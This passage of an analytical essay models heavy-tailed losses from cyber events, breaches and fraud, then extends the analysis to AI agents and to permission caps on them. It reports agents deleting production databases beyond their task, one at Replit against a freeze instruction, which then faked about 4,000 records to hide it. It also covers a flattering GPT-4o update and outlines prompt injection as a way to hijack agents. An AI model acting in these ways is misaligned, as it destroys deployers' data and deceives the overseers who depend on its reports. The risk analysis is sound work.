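This choice also affects how well the model matches the past. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, an event ten times as large costs $10 billion, and the model predicts about one such event every 28 years. The catalogue contains nine since 1998. Most of them happened before 2005, but even the three since then are more than the model predicts. If the comparison starts from CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion instead, only one event since 2005 was ten times as large, which fits the prediction.

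### Whether such losses are insurable

Henderson and colleagues conclude that cyber catastrophes are a more acceptable risk for insurers than many people believe. A loss of $200 billion would be huge but not unprecedented. In the last 20 years, five natural disasters each cost more than $100 billion after adjusting for inflation, two of them more than $200 billion. If cyber losses of that size occur only once in a century or two, insurers already face natural disasters that cost as much and happen more often.

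This comparison is fair for a loss of $200 billion, but a tail index of 0.74 implies that even larger losses contribute most of the expected cost. If events of at least $2 billion occur every 4.2 years and their losses follow a power law with that index, those between $2 billion and $200 billion cost an average of $3.1 billion a year. The average rises to $6.8 billion when events up to $2 trillion are included, and to $13.5 billion with events up to $20 trillion. Without an upper limit, it is infinite. An insurer that wants to charge for the whole risk therefore needs to know the maximum loss, which it cannot learn from five years of claims.

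The maximum loss may be lower than a pure power law suggests. The number of victims can't exceed the number of organizations that use the affected software. Actuarial Review cites Johansmeyer's argument that cyber losses have a lower ceiling because the damage, unlike the destruction of a building, is often reversible. People also react to limit the damage. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that had not yet been infected shut down their computers to protect them. But reacting takes time, and CrowdStrike's file did most of its damage within 78 minutes. Reactions can also do harm, as when the retrying programs that Gunawi and colleagues describe made the outage worse.

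The infinite mean also depends on the assumption that cost is proportional to the number of victims. If cost instead grows as the number of victims raised to a power γ, the chance that the cost exceeds x is the chance that the number of victims exceeds a multiple of x^(1/γ), so the tail index of the cost is α/γ. With α = 0.74, the expected cost is finite if γ is below 0.74, which means that an event with ten times as many victims costs less than 5.5 times as much. The four known catastrophes are too few to estimate γ.

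Variation in outage length would matter much less. If the number of victims has a tail index of 0.74, and durations follow Dunne and Malone's lognormal distribution and are independent of the number of victims, the cost still has a tail index of 0.74. A very costly event is only about 1.6 times as likely as it would be if every outage lasted the median time.

At least one of the paper's authors, John Wingate, has a commercial interest in the question. Envelop Risk, which underwrites cyber reinsurance (insurance for insurers), lists him as its chief technology officer. The two reviewers thanked by name in the paper, David Ross and Simon Welton, are also executives there. Henderson and colleagues credit Johansmeyer, whose catalogue they rely on, with substantially refining their argument, and the Geneva Association (2026) lists him under both Price Forbes Re and the University of Kent. A reinsurer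 benefits if its customers and investors see cyber risk as manageable, though it also loses money if it underestimates that risk. Although these ties don't show that the calculations are wrong, they are a reason to want the same analysis from someone with other claims data, which Henderson and colleagues themselves invite.

### Data breaches

Researchers have studied the tail of data breaches for longer, because many laws require organizations to disclose breaches. Researchers usually measure a breach's size by the number of personal records exposed, such as names with credit card or social security numbers.

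Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analyzed 956 breaches between 2000 and 2008. The sizes of breaches above about 70,000 records followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1, close to the figure that Henderson and colleagues later found for victim counts. A stretched exponential, which has a somewhat lighter tail and an extra parameter, did not fit the data better. The distribution was about the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

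They also proposed an explanation based on the sizes of the organizations:

1. The number of organizations larger than S falls roughly in proportion to 1/S.
2. The largest breaches at organizations of size S grow roughly as S^1.3.
3. Only organizations larger than some multiple of V^(1/1.3) can therefore lose V records, and their number falls as V^(−0.77).

The exponent of 0.77 is within the margin of error of the measured 0.7, so there is little left for differences between breaches at the same organization to explain. Maillart and Sornette infer that once attackers are inside, stealing many records is not much harder than stealing a few. If so, the heavy tail comes mainly from the exposures, as it does for the agent described earlier that forfeits a fixed share of every contract.

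With α below 1, the total number of stolen records also grows faster than linearly with time, even if the rate of attacks and the distribution of their sizes stay the same. For α = 0.7, the total grows roughly as t^(1/0.7), so doubling the observation period multiplies it by about 2.7. This makes it hard to tell whether breaches are getting worse.

In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. They estimated that the tail exponent α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means that very large breaches made up a growing share of the total. They also found strong statistical evidence of a maximum breach size, about 200 million records at the time, and expected it to grow by half within five years. In a simpler version of their model, with α = 0.47 and a maximum of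 152 million records, the average large breach exposed 3.1 million.

*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) used US data through September 2017, which included a breach of 3 billion records at a web company, more than that maximum. If the maximum in the simpler model were 3 billion, the average large breach would expose about 15 million records, five times the earlier estimate. Even if a statistical test finds that the largest observations so far cluster below some level, the next one may exceed it.

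Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, instead described breach sizes with a lognormal and found that breaches had not become larger or more frequent. They argued that a heavy-tailed distribution was enough to explain the apparent growth. The 2019 study did find that hacking was becoming more frequent and more severe, but a lognormal and a Pareto with a maximum fitted the sizes of hacks equally well. The choice of distribution therefore remains unresolved, much as it does for operational losses at banks. All the studies found an extremely heavy tail over the range they observed. In the 2019 data, one in ten breaches of more than 10,000 records exceeded a million.

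If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power γ, the tail index for cost is again α/γ, where α is the tail index for records. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of γ. Jacobs found 0.76 for breaches of up to 100,000 records, while Romanosky, who included larger breaches, found only 0.3. If α is 0.7, the first estimate gives a tail index of 0.92 for cost, with an infinite mean, and the second gives 2.3, with a finite mean and variance.

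Cost data suggest a heavier tail. Eling and Wirfs studied 1,579 breach-related losses of more than $100,000 and found a median of $1.5 million and a mean of $43 million, 29 times as large. For a Pareto with α = 2.3, the mean would be only 1.3 times the median. The database probably overrepresents large losses, but that alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Breaches involving the same number of records can evidently differ enormously in cost, depending on factors such as the kind of data, how long the thieves had to use it and how regulators respond. So although a firm can lose no more records than it holds, it cannot work out the maximum cost of a breach from that number.

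## Whether losses from AI agents follow the same pattern

No one appears to have published a distribution of the money lost through AI agents' actions. The case for a heavy tail therefore rests mainly on an inference from people and ordinary programs:

1. Losses from actions that people and programs take without case-by-case approval are heavy-tailed.
2. The heavy tail comes from the exposures and connections that an action can reach.
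3. AI agents act on the same exposures.
4. Losses from AI agents will therefore be heavy-tailed too.

### Whether past losses came from delegated actions

Much of the loss data covers losses from causes other than autonomous actions. The largest category of losses at US banks includes settlements over policies that senior managers chose, and many cyber losses begin with an attacker. Some of the data also has fairly mild tails. The tail index α is about 3 for stock returns, and a lognormal distribution fits the repair times of one cloud system.

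Occupational fraud is a closer comparison, because employees and managers took the money without anyone approving each step. The costliest 1% of cases probably account for at least half of total losses. But unlike an agent that misreads a field, a thief chooses how much to take. The evidence on honest mistakes by delegates consists of a few incidents, such as Knight Capital's, which are famous because they were so large.

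The data therefore support the broader claim that losses in organizations tend to be very unequal in size, whatever causes them. Losses from honest mistakes by delegates probably follow the same pattern, but nobody has measured their tail separately.

### Whether exposures produce the tail

Data breaches provide the best support, because the sizes of the organizations that hold the records almost fully explain the tail index of breach sizes. The trading cases also fit, since each loss was a modest percentage of a position that had grown far too large.

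Fraud fits less well. The median loss hardly varies with the number of people the victim employs. It is higher when the fraudster is an owner or executive than when they are an ordinary employee, but less than ten times as high. Individual frauds range from a few hundred dollars to many millions, so most of the spread must come from something other than the victim's size or the fraudster's position.

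The inference can hold despite this objection, because exposures need not be the only cause of heavy-tailed losses. If the fraction lost is independent of the exposure, other sources of variation can make the tail heavier but not lighter.

The independence assumption is the weak point, because people usually guard large sums more carefully than small ones. If the loss from an error grows only with the square root of the contract's value, an error on a contract 100 times larger loses ten times as much. Contract values with α = 1.1 then produce losses with α = 2.2, which have a finite variance. Whether an agent's losses have the same tail as its exposures therefore depends on whether its deployer adds protection as the stakes rise.

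### Whether agents reach the same exposures

Many deployers give agents only small tasks. If contract values have a tail index (α) of 1.1 and the chance that an agent handles a contract of value V is proportional to V^(−0.5), the values of the contracts it handles have a tail index of 1.6. A company that gives agents only its cheapest purchases could therefore have a much lighter tail of losses than its size suggests.

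This protection may be weakening. Robinhood, Coinbase and three other platforms introduced AI trading agents for ordinary customers in 2026, according to K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026), republished from the financial site Finder. However, Robinhood requires a dedicated, separately funded account, which limits what the agent can access.

The assigned task can also be a poor guide to an agent's exposure. In April 2026 a coding agent working on a routine task in a test environment deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The exposure was everything the agent's credentials could reach, and any estimate of the task's risk probably left that out.

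### Whether agents would err in the same way

Even with the same exposures, AI agents may make different mistakes from people. They may almost never hide trading losses, as Nick Leeson did at Barings, but they may misread an instruction that any clerk would understand. An agent and a person with the same access could therefore cause different losses.

The heaviest-tailed kind of error eventually dominates, however rare it is. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 errors a year, of which 9,900 are routine, with light-tailed losses that average $100. Losses from the other 100 follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and α = 1.5, which gives a mean of $3,000. A better model then eliminates 90% of the routine errors and none of the others.

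| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per year | 10,000 | 1,090 |
| Expected annual cost | $1.29 million | $399,000 |
| Average cost per error | $129 | $366 |
| Chance per year of a loss above $1 million | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Expected cost falls by more than two-thirds, but the chance of a million-dollar loss has not changed. A deployer who sees 89% fewer errors may respond by raising the agent's spending limit.

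This argument shows that agents' losses remain heavy-tailed, but not that severe losses are frequent enough to matter in practice. If severe errors fell from 100 a year to one per century, the tail index would still be 1.5, but most deployers could ignore the tail.

### What could make the tail heavier

Agents can work so fast that few people could notice a mistake and intervene. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted the files in that time. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletions to how the agent handled junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders.

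The effect of speed on the tail depends on how a loss grows. If an agent loses money at a steady rate, doubling its speed doubles every loss and leaves α unchanged. If the loss compounds, α equals the rate of detection divided by the rate of growth. The loss from the fault described earlier doubled every hour and had α = 1. If a faster agent made it double every 15 minutes while people checked as often as before, α would fall to 0.25. Keeping α at 1 would require checking four times as often.

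Agents also run unattended for longer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, AI researchers and others, estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows about eightfold per year. As tasks get longer, people who check the work only at the end will check less often. The report adds that agents often fail silently. An agent may appear to be working normally while it produces plausible but wrong results, which lowers the rate of detection further.

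Attackers can also change the tail, because an attacker who takes control of an agent will look for the largest account, while honest errors strike accounts more or less at random. Agents give attackers a new way in because they read web pages and e-mails, where an attacker can plant instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. If account sizes have α = 1.5 and attackers choose accounts with a probability proportional to their size, rather than at random, the tail index of the losses falls from 1.5 to 0.5, up to the size of the largest account.

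This is still mostly a forecast at the largest scale. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that spread from agent to agent and attacks that work on many models at once, but according to Trout and colleagues, none of these has yet caused a major loss.

### Copies of the same model

Employees make different mistakes, but copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% annual chance of losing $100,000. The expected total loss is $1 million a year whether the agents fail independently or together. If they fail independently, the chance of losing more than $2.5 million in a year is less than 1 in 50,000. If they all fail together, there is a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million. Each deployer's risk is the same in both cases, so the added risk falls on whoever covers the combined losses, such as an insurer.

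Correlation matters less when individual losses are very heavy-tailed. If n deployers all suffer the same Pareto loss with tail exponent α at once, the chance of a very large total is about n^(α−1) times what it would be if their losses were independent. For 1,000 deployers, the factor is 32 with α = 1.5 but only 2 with α = 1.1, because a single enormous loss could produce the same total. Shared models therefore increase the risk most when each deployer's own loss is moderate. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, was costly mainly because one faulty file disabled millions of machines at once.

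Trout and colleagues estimate that three model providers serve over 80% of deployments, citing Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Using a survey of about 500 US business decision-makers and a model of the market, the report estimates that Anthropic receives 40% of what businesses spend on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total. These figures measure spending rather than deployments, and they do not separate agents from other uses.

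Menlo Ventures is also a major investor in Anthropic, according to Dataconomy. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from the rival firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), instead puts OpenAI in the lead, with about 56% of spending. The 100 executives in that survey expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, which notes that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Each firm thus found that a company it invests in leads, but both surveys give the three providers almost 90% combined.

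For correlated failure, the largest provider's share matters more than the combined share of all three, because a fault at one provider does not normally affect the others. On these figures, a fault at the largest provider could affect 40% to 56% of the market by spending. Among coding tools, Tully and colleagues put Anthropic's share at 54%. Faults common to all language models could affect more of the market.

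Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a failure might not spread this far. Each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well when a model stops responding, but it helps less when a model gives wrong responses, since someone has to notice the fault before switching. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that the model flattered them and could reinforce their delusions. The model had stayed online, so the fault would not have triggered a backup.

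### What could make the tail lighter

Software can log every action an agent takes, which is rarely possible with employees. Complete logs help investigators find the cause of a loss and may reveal a fault while it is still small. But they help end a loss sooner only if a person or program responds to them, and nobody at Knight acted on the e-mails its systems sent.

Deployers can also stop an agent instantly, while dismissing an employee or revoking a trader's authority takes time. This limits losses that build up over hours, but not losses from a single irreversible action, such as a cryptocurrency transfer, or from a deletion that takes nine seconds. In those cases, the damage depends on what the agent could access and whether anyone can undo it.

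A narrow role can put a hard upper limit on losses. An agent that can spend at most $500 from a separate account cannot lose $1 million, however heavy-tailed its losses would otherwise be. The limit has to cover indirect harm as well, because an agent without any budget can still delete data or promise a customer a refund.

Agents may also have less reason to hide losses. Leeson hid his, which gave them time to grow, but an agent has no job or bonus to protect. Agents may still report dishonestly, however. In a 2025 case that Trout and colleagues describe, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then created about 4,000 false records to cover it up. For losses that compound, better detection would raise α and concealment would lower it, so whether agents hide losses matters as much as how often they make errors.

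Nobody has measured whether the mechanisms that make the tail of losses heavier outweigh those that make it lighter. Most of the mechanisms that make it heavier come with the technology, but the deployer has to add most of the protections. An agent with unrestricted credentials and no monitoring may therefore have a heavier tail than an employee in the same job. If the agent has a small separate budget instead, its tail may be much lighter than the employee's.

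### Databases that agents deleted

The PocketOS deletion is the best-documented recent case. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database in about nine seconds, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and disrupted the business for 30 hours. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes the agent's explanation that it had acted "to 'fix' the credential mismatch". Such explanations are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because a model can give a plausible account that doesn't match the actual cause.

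The agent's error only partly caused the loss. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the cloud provider's software also wiped the backups after the agent deleted the main database. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many commenters blamed the company's founder, Jer Crane. Both points fit the premise that losses depend on what an action can reach. With a restricted credential or a separate backup, the same command would have caused very little loss.

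The reported damage also changed within days. Crane first wrote that three months of reservations were gone, but PocketOS recovered the data two days later. An incident database would list either the destruction of a company's records or a 30-hour outage, depending on when the entry was written. It would not include a sum of money in either case, because the news reports don't give one.

Similar cases followed. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that a developer's agent mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data. The title quotes the agent's message to the developer, so this agent disclosed its error. In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised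 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). That loss may be far larger than the others, but again there is no reliable figure.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products that protect against such damage, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem. The count still suggests that the famous cases are not isolated, but it does not show how the losses were distributed.

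### A transfer of about $250,000

On February 22, 2026, an AI trading agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X, but instead sent its entire holding of a token called LOBSTAR. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent days earlier, instructed it to "make no mistakes", and given it $50,000.

BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about $310, but sent 52.4 million, about a thousand times as many. BlockEden.xyz calls this a decimal error, but Pash says the agent had lost its conversation record in a crash, lost track of a large allocation of tokens already in its wallet, and acted on a mistaken balance.

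Estimates of the loss vary by a factor of eleven:

| Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Intended tip | about $310 |
| Value according to the agent | about $250,000 |
| Value according to the OECD's incident monitor | $441,000 |
| Amount realized in the market | about $40,000 |

The OECD's higher figure comes from an AI-generated summary in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The market value was much lower because the transfer made up 5% of all LOBSTAR tokens, too many to sell without depressing the price. Even by the lowest measure, the agent gave away about 130 times what it intended.

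On paper, the transfer was also worth at least five times the $50,000 that Pash had provided. The wallet had come to hold much more than this initial budget, so the budget did not limit how much the deployer could lose.

This is one of the few cases where readers can compare the intended payment with the actual one. It shows that an agent's payment can be wrong by three orders of magnitude, but the shape of a distribution can't be estimated from one loss. The case is also famous because the error was so large, and a bot that sent $620 instead of $310 would not have made the news.

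### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues try to estimate whether AI is becoming safer per unit of use, much as road safety can be measured by deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports and volunteers; disclosures by OpenAI; disclosures by Anthropic; and lawsuits. Their usage index combines numbers of users, messages, units of text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years.

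The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions that left out one or two series. But the only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about an eighth. Part of the larger fall may therefore come from combining series that measure different things.

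The index has only three annual data points and mostly measures consumer misuse and legal disputes, not errors by agents. For example, it includes accounts that Anthropic banned, which may represent prevented harm. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that the index provides no information about the distribution of losses.

Trout and colleagues argue that the worst incidents are becoming costlier. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honor. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements in AI search results, which it said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies, which Trout and colleagues expect could settle for millions each.

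The largest loss can grow without the tail getting heavier. If α = 1.1 and the distribution of losses stays the same, quadrupling the number of incidents in two years will typically make the largest loss in a year 3.5 times as large. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is far greater than that, but Trout and colleagues chose these examples because they were striking. None of the three involved an agent that spent money or changed data. They conclude only that, without efforts to control it, the distribution of losses from agents "could become heavy-tailed". Several co-authors work for insurers, which would benefit from demand for coverage.

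### Severity without amounts

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) contained 1,498 incidents in June 2026, which would be plenty for estimating a tail with the methods described earlier. But those methods need amounts, and the tracker rates severity in ordered steps. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, attribute the use of ordered steps to numerical scores that are often missing or inconsistent, and to disagreement among raters caused by incomplete reports. Ordered steps let an analyst rank incidents without claiming to know how much worse one was than another.

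A tail index depends on the relative sizes of losses, which severity ratings alone don't provide. Suppose 90 incidents are rated minor, nine moderate and one severe. If typical losses at the three levels are $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, the severe incident accounts for under 3% of the total loss. If the ratings are the same but typical losses are $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million, it accounts for about 91%.

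A larger database, *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), does not solve this. It draws on hundreds of millions of news articles, but it records severity as a label that a language model extracts from the text, not as a sum of money.

The databases also don't record how much AI systems are used, so their incident counts can't be converted into rates. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that more reports can mean more harm per use, more use or more attention from journalists. News reports also leave out most minor events. Autonomous vehicles are an exception, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions and has records of the miles driven. No comparable public record covers the payments, orders and deletions that AI agents make. The EU's AI Act does require reports of serious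 incidents involving high-risk systems, but Trout and colleagues expect that much of this information will be available only to regulators.

### Severity scores for language models

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) systematically measured the severity of AI errors, though not in money. It tested 21 open-weight (publicly downloadable) language models on 10,000 factual questions in eight subjects. Other AI models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in half-point steps.

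Wang then applied a formula from seismology, under which the number of errors at or above severity m is proportional to 10^(−bm). When the slope b is smaller, a larger share of the errors are severe. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B would rank equally in an evaluation that reported only error rates, because both gave wrong answers 58.6% of the time. Their slopes, however, were 0.655 and 1.122. Under the fitted formula, about 4.9% of DeepSeek's errors above the threshold would exceed it by at least two points, compared with 0.6% of Ministral's.

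Wang reports that 85 of the 210 pairs of models have error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. This count uses scores based on human judgment, and it looks too high. The human raters scored only 519 answers from 15 models, which form 105 pairs. With about 35 answers per model, the confidence intervals for two slopes near 1 would overlap unless the slopes differed by about 0.66, but the slopes from human ratings all lie between 0.72 and 1.27, so no two differ by more than 0.55. The AI judges' scores alone give 31 pairs, which is easier to defend, although other ways of combining the judges' scores gave between 7 and 58. In every version, some models with similar error rates differ in the severity of their errors.

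A stretched exponential, which can fall more slowly than an ordinary exponential, fitted best for 13 of the 21 models. A power law with a cutoff fitted best for four, and an ordinary exponential for the other four. A pure power law fitted best for none. Wang calls the distributions heavy-tailed only in the sense that most fall more slowly than an exponential over the range of the scale, and says a bounded scale cannot support claims about the far tail.

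The absence of a power law in the scores is not evidence against one in dollars, because the scores don't measure how much money each error would cost. If each additional point multiplies the cost of an error by ten, an exponential distribution of scores with slope b becomes a power law in dollars with tail index α = b, up to the top of the scale. The tail index would be 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. If each point instead adds $1,000, no error can cost more than $4,000.

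The scale also measures how wrong an answer is, not what someone does with it. An invented court ruling in a legal filing could lose a case, while an invented date in a pub quiz costs nothing, yet both might score 4. Most of the variation in financial losses that matters for the tail may therefore be among answers that share the top score.

There are further reasons not to apply the results to today's best agents. Wang excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and proprietary models. The models in the study answered isolated questions in at most 500 tokens (short pieces of text) and took no actions that could have consequences. An agent can look up a fact or test its work before acting, which may prevent some fabrications. It can also build many later steps on one wrong belief, which a test made up of isolated questions cannot measure.

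It is also unclear whether larger models have heavier tails. Wang found this pattern among models that use all their parameters for every answer, but it reversed when the analysis included milder errors.

Wang also used errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors each of the 21 models would make on hard ones. The forecasts ranked the models better than chance, but they were too low for 17 models and too high for none. A deployer who tests an agent on simple tasks and extrapolates to difficult ones could likewise underestimate how many severe errors it will make.

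### What is measured and what is inferred

Researchers have measured very heavy tails in data breaches, occupational fraud and bank losses. They have also measured differences in error severity between language models. Both investors' surveys found that spending on models is highly concentrated. In documented cases, agents have destroyed a company's data in seconds and sent a thousand times the intended payment.

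The claim that AI agents' financial losses are heavy-tailed is an inference. The inference is well supported for agents with broad credentials, because their actions put the same unequal amounts at risk as people's do, and no known mechanism reliably makes agents more careful as the stakes rise. It is weak for agents that work within small, separate budgets. No data support a particular value of α for agents or show whether their losses have a heavier or lighter tail than those of the people they replace.

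An analyst would need only about 80 losses above a common threshold to distinguish a tail index of 1.1 from one of 1.5 four times out of five. Cyera's list already has more than twice that many cases, but it doesn't give a dollar amount for each one, and its selection of cases depends on which losses made the news.

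## Limits on what an agent may do

Nobody yet knows the tail index of an agent's losses, but a deployer can restrict how much the agent can lose. A permission limit is a technical or contractual bound on what an agent may do, such as a maximum payment. Such a limit can remove a larger share of the expected loss when the tail is heavier.

### What a cap removes

Suppose a cap stops every loss at an amount c, so a loss that would have reached X costs the smaller of X and c. For a Pareto distribution with minimum loss m and any α other than 1, the average capped loss is

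E[min(X, c)] = m + (m − m(m/c)^(α−1))/(α − 1)

This result comes from integrating P(X > x) from x = 0 to x = c. The probability is 1 below m, which gives the first term, and (m/x)^α between m and c, which gives the second. If α is above 1, the cap removes a fraction (m/c)^(α−1)/α of the expected loss. For an exponential distribution with mean μ, the fraction is e^(−c/μ).

All three distributions below have a mean loss of $10,000, so m is $3,333 for α = 1.5 and $909 for α = 1.1.

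| Cap | Removed, exponential | Removed, α = 1.5 | Removed, α = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 37% | 38% | 72% |
| $100,000 | 0.005% | 12% | 57% |
| $1 million | practically 0% | 4% | 45% |

A cap of $100,000 has almost no effect under the exponential distribution, because losses that large hardly ever occur. Under the two Pareto distributions, losses reach the cap about equally often, once in 164 errors for α = 1.5 and once in 176 for α = 1.1. But without the cap, those losses would exceed $100,000 by an average of $200,000 for α = 1.5 and $1 million for α = 1.1.

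If α is 1 or less, the cap turns an infinite expected loss into a finite one. With α = 0.8 and a minimum loss of $1,000, the average loss is about $8,600 under a $100,000 cap and $15,900 under a $1 million cap. The expected loss then depends as much on the cap the deployer chooses as on the agent's behavior.

A cap also makes losses easier to budget for and their average easier to estimate. With α = 1.5 and a $100,000 cap, 1,000 errors cost about $8.8 million in total, and 95% of the time the total is within about $0.7 million of that. With α = 1.1 and the same cap, about 2,200 errors are enough to estimate the average loss to within 10%. Without the cap, the deployer would need billions of errors because the average converges so slowly.

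These calculations assume that the cap limits the loss itself. Most real limits restrict actions instead, and the loss from an action can be much larger than the amount the limit specifies.

### Kinds of limit and what each one misses

The simplest limit caps each action, for example at $1,000 per payment. This bounds the damage from one wrong amount and would have blocked the $250,000 transfer by the trading agent Lobstar Wilde. But it doesn't cap the total loss from repeated errors. The agent described earlier, which overpaid by $500 on each of 2,000 orders, could lose $1 million without any payment exceeding $1,000.

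A limit on the running total, say $20,000 a month, would stop that agent much sooner. It would miss errors that stay under the limit each month, which could still cost up to $240,000 a year. The limit also has to be able to block payments, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million account limit, which could not block orders.

Rate limits restrict the number or value of actions in a short period. If an agent can make ten payments an hour of up to $1,000 each and nobody checks on it for eight hours overnight, it can spend at most $80,000 in that time. A rate limit only slows losses, so it bounds the total loss only if someone intervenes. The limit should also be a fixed number, because one set as a share of trading volume, like the seller's in the 2010 flash crash, loosens when volume surges.

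Some harms can't be priced when the agent acts, so the deployer has to limit the kinds of action the agent may take. The supplies agent, for example, might be allowed to order from five suppliers but have no access to the customer database. These limits remove whole sources of loss, but an agent can still misuse the actions it is allowed, as when an agent that can only send e-mail promises a customer a refund.

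The deployer can also restrict the agent to reversible actions, or delay irreversible ones. A payment might wait 24 hours before it leaves the account, and deleted files might stay in a recycle bin for 30 days. This limits losses that someone notices within the waiting period. It doesn't protect against errors that surface months later, or against actions that also destroy the safeguard, as when the deletion of PocketOS's database also wiped its backups.

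Finally, a limit can cover all of a deployer's agents together. If 200 agents each have a $20,000 monthly budget, a shared fault can cost $4 million in a month, even though every individual limit works. A company-wide limit of $500,000 would contain that loss, but it would also stop the healthy agents once the faulty ones had used it up. A company-wide limit does not help an insurer who covers 1,000 companies that all run the same model.

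### Small payments with large consequences

A cap on an agent's payments limits the deployer's loss only if the deployer can't lose more than the agent pays out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines a user who asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses everything because the agent places an unauthorized leveraged bet. If the bet had 20-to-1 leverage, the $10,000 deposit would control a $200,000 position. If the price then jumped 8% against the agent before the broker could close the position, the loss would be $16,000, even though the agent paid out only $10,000.

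Contracts have a similar effect. An agent with a $1,000 payment limit could sign a three-year subscription at $900 a month and commit the company to $32,400. Blocking the later payments would not cancel the debt. An agent can also delete or disclose data without making a payment. A single command deleted PocketOS's database, and an e-mail with the wrong file attached can expose every customer's data.

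A better limit is therefore based on the most an action could lose. For leveraged trades, that means limiting the size of the position instead of the deposit. A contract's full value should count toward the limit on the day the agent signs it. For data, the deployer can limit how many records the agent can read or delete. Some actions have no maximum loss, such as selling an option on an asset whose price can rise without limit. Capping the price of such an action can't limit the loss, so the deployer has to forbid it or approve each case.

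Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, propose a way to find such actions in advance. They distinguish an AI system's affordances (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world) from its permissions (its authorizations to use them). For each affordance, the deployer asks whether the task needs it, what every action it allows could lead to, and how a failure could spread through connected systems. The deployer then grants only the permissions the task requires. The PocketOS agent's affordance was the credential, and this exercise would have shown that the credential could be used to delete live data. Stix and colleagues wrote about the loss of human control over advanced AI, and they do not estimate how much risk the method removes.

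### The market access rule

US stockbrokers have had to apply several of these limits since 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers such access. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains the main requirements. A broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, above a preset total. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders of unreasonable size or price, whether judged individually or together over a short time. The broker must have exclusive control over the financial limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

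The rule covers orders from both people and programs. It does not cover futures, so it would not have applied to the futures sales at the start of the May 2010 flash crash, even if it had been in force then.

Brokers set the thresholds themselves, using "reasonable business judgment", and the rule has often failed at this step. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014 because its limits were too high to be effective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed orders of 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading. Limits for other strategies went up to 25 million shares, and the firm cut them to 50,000 after the investigation began.

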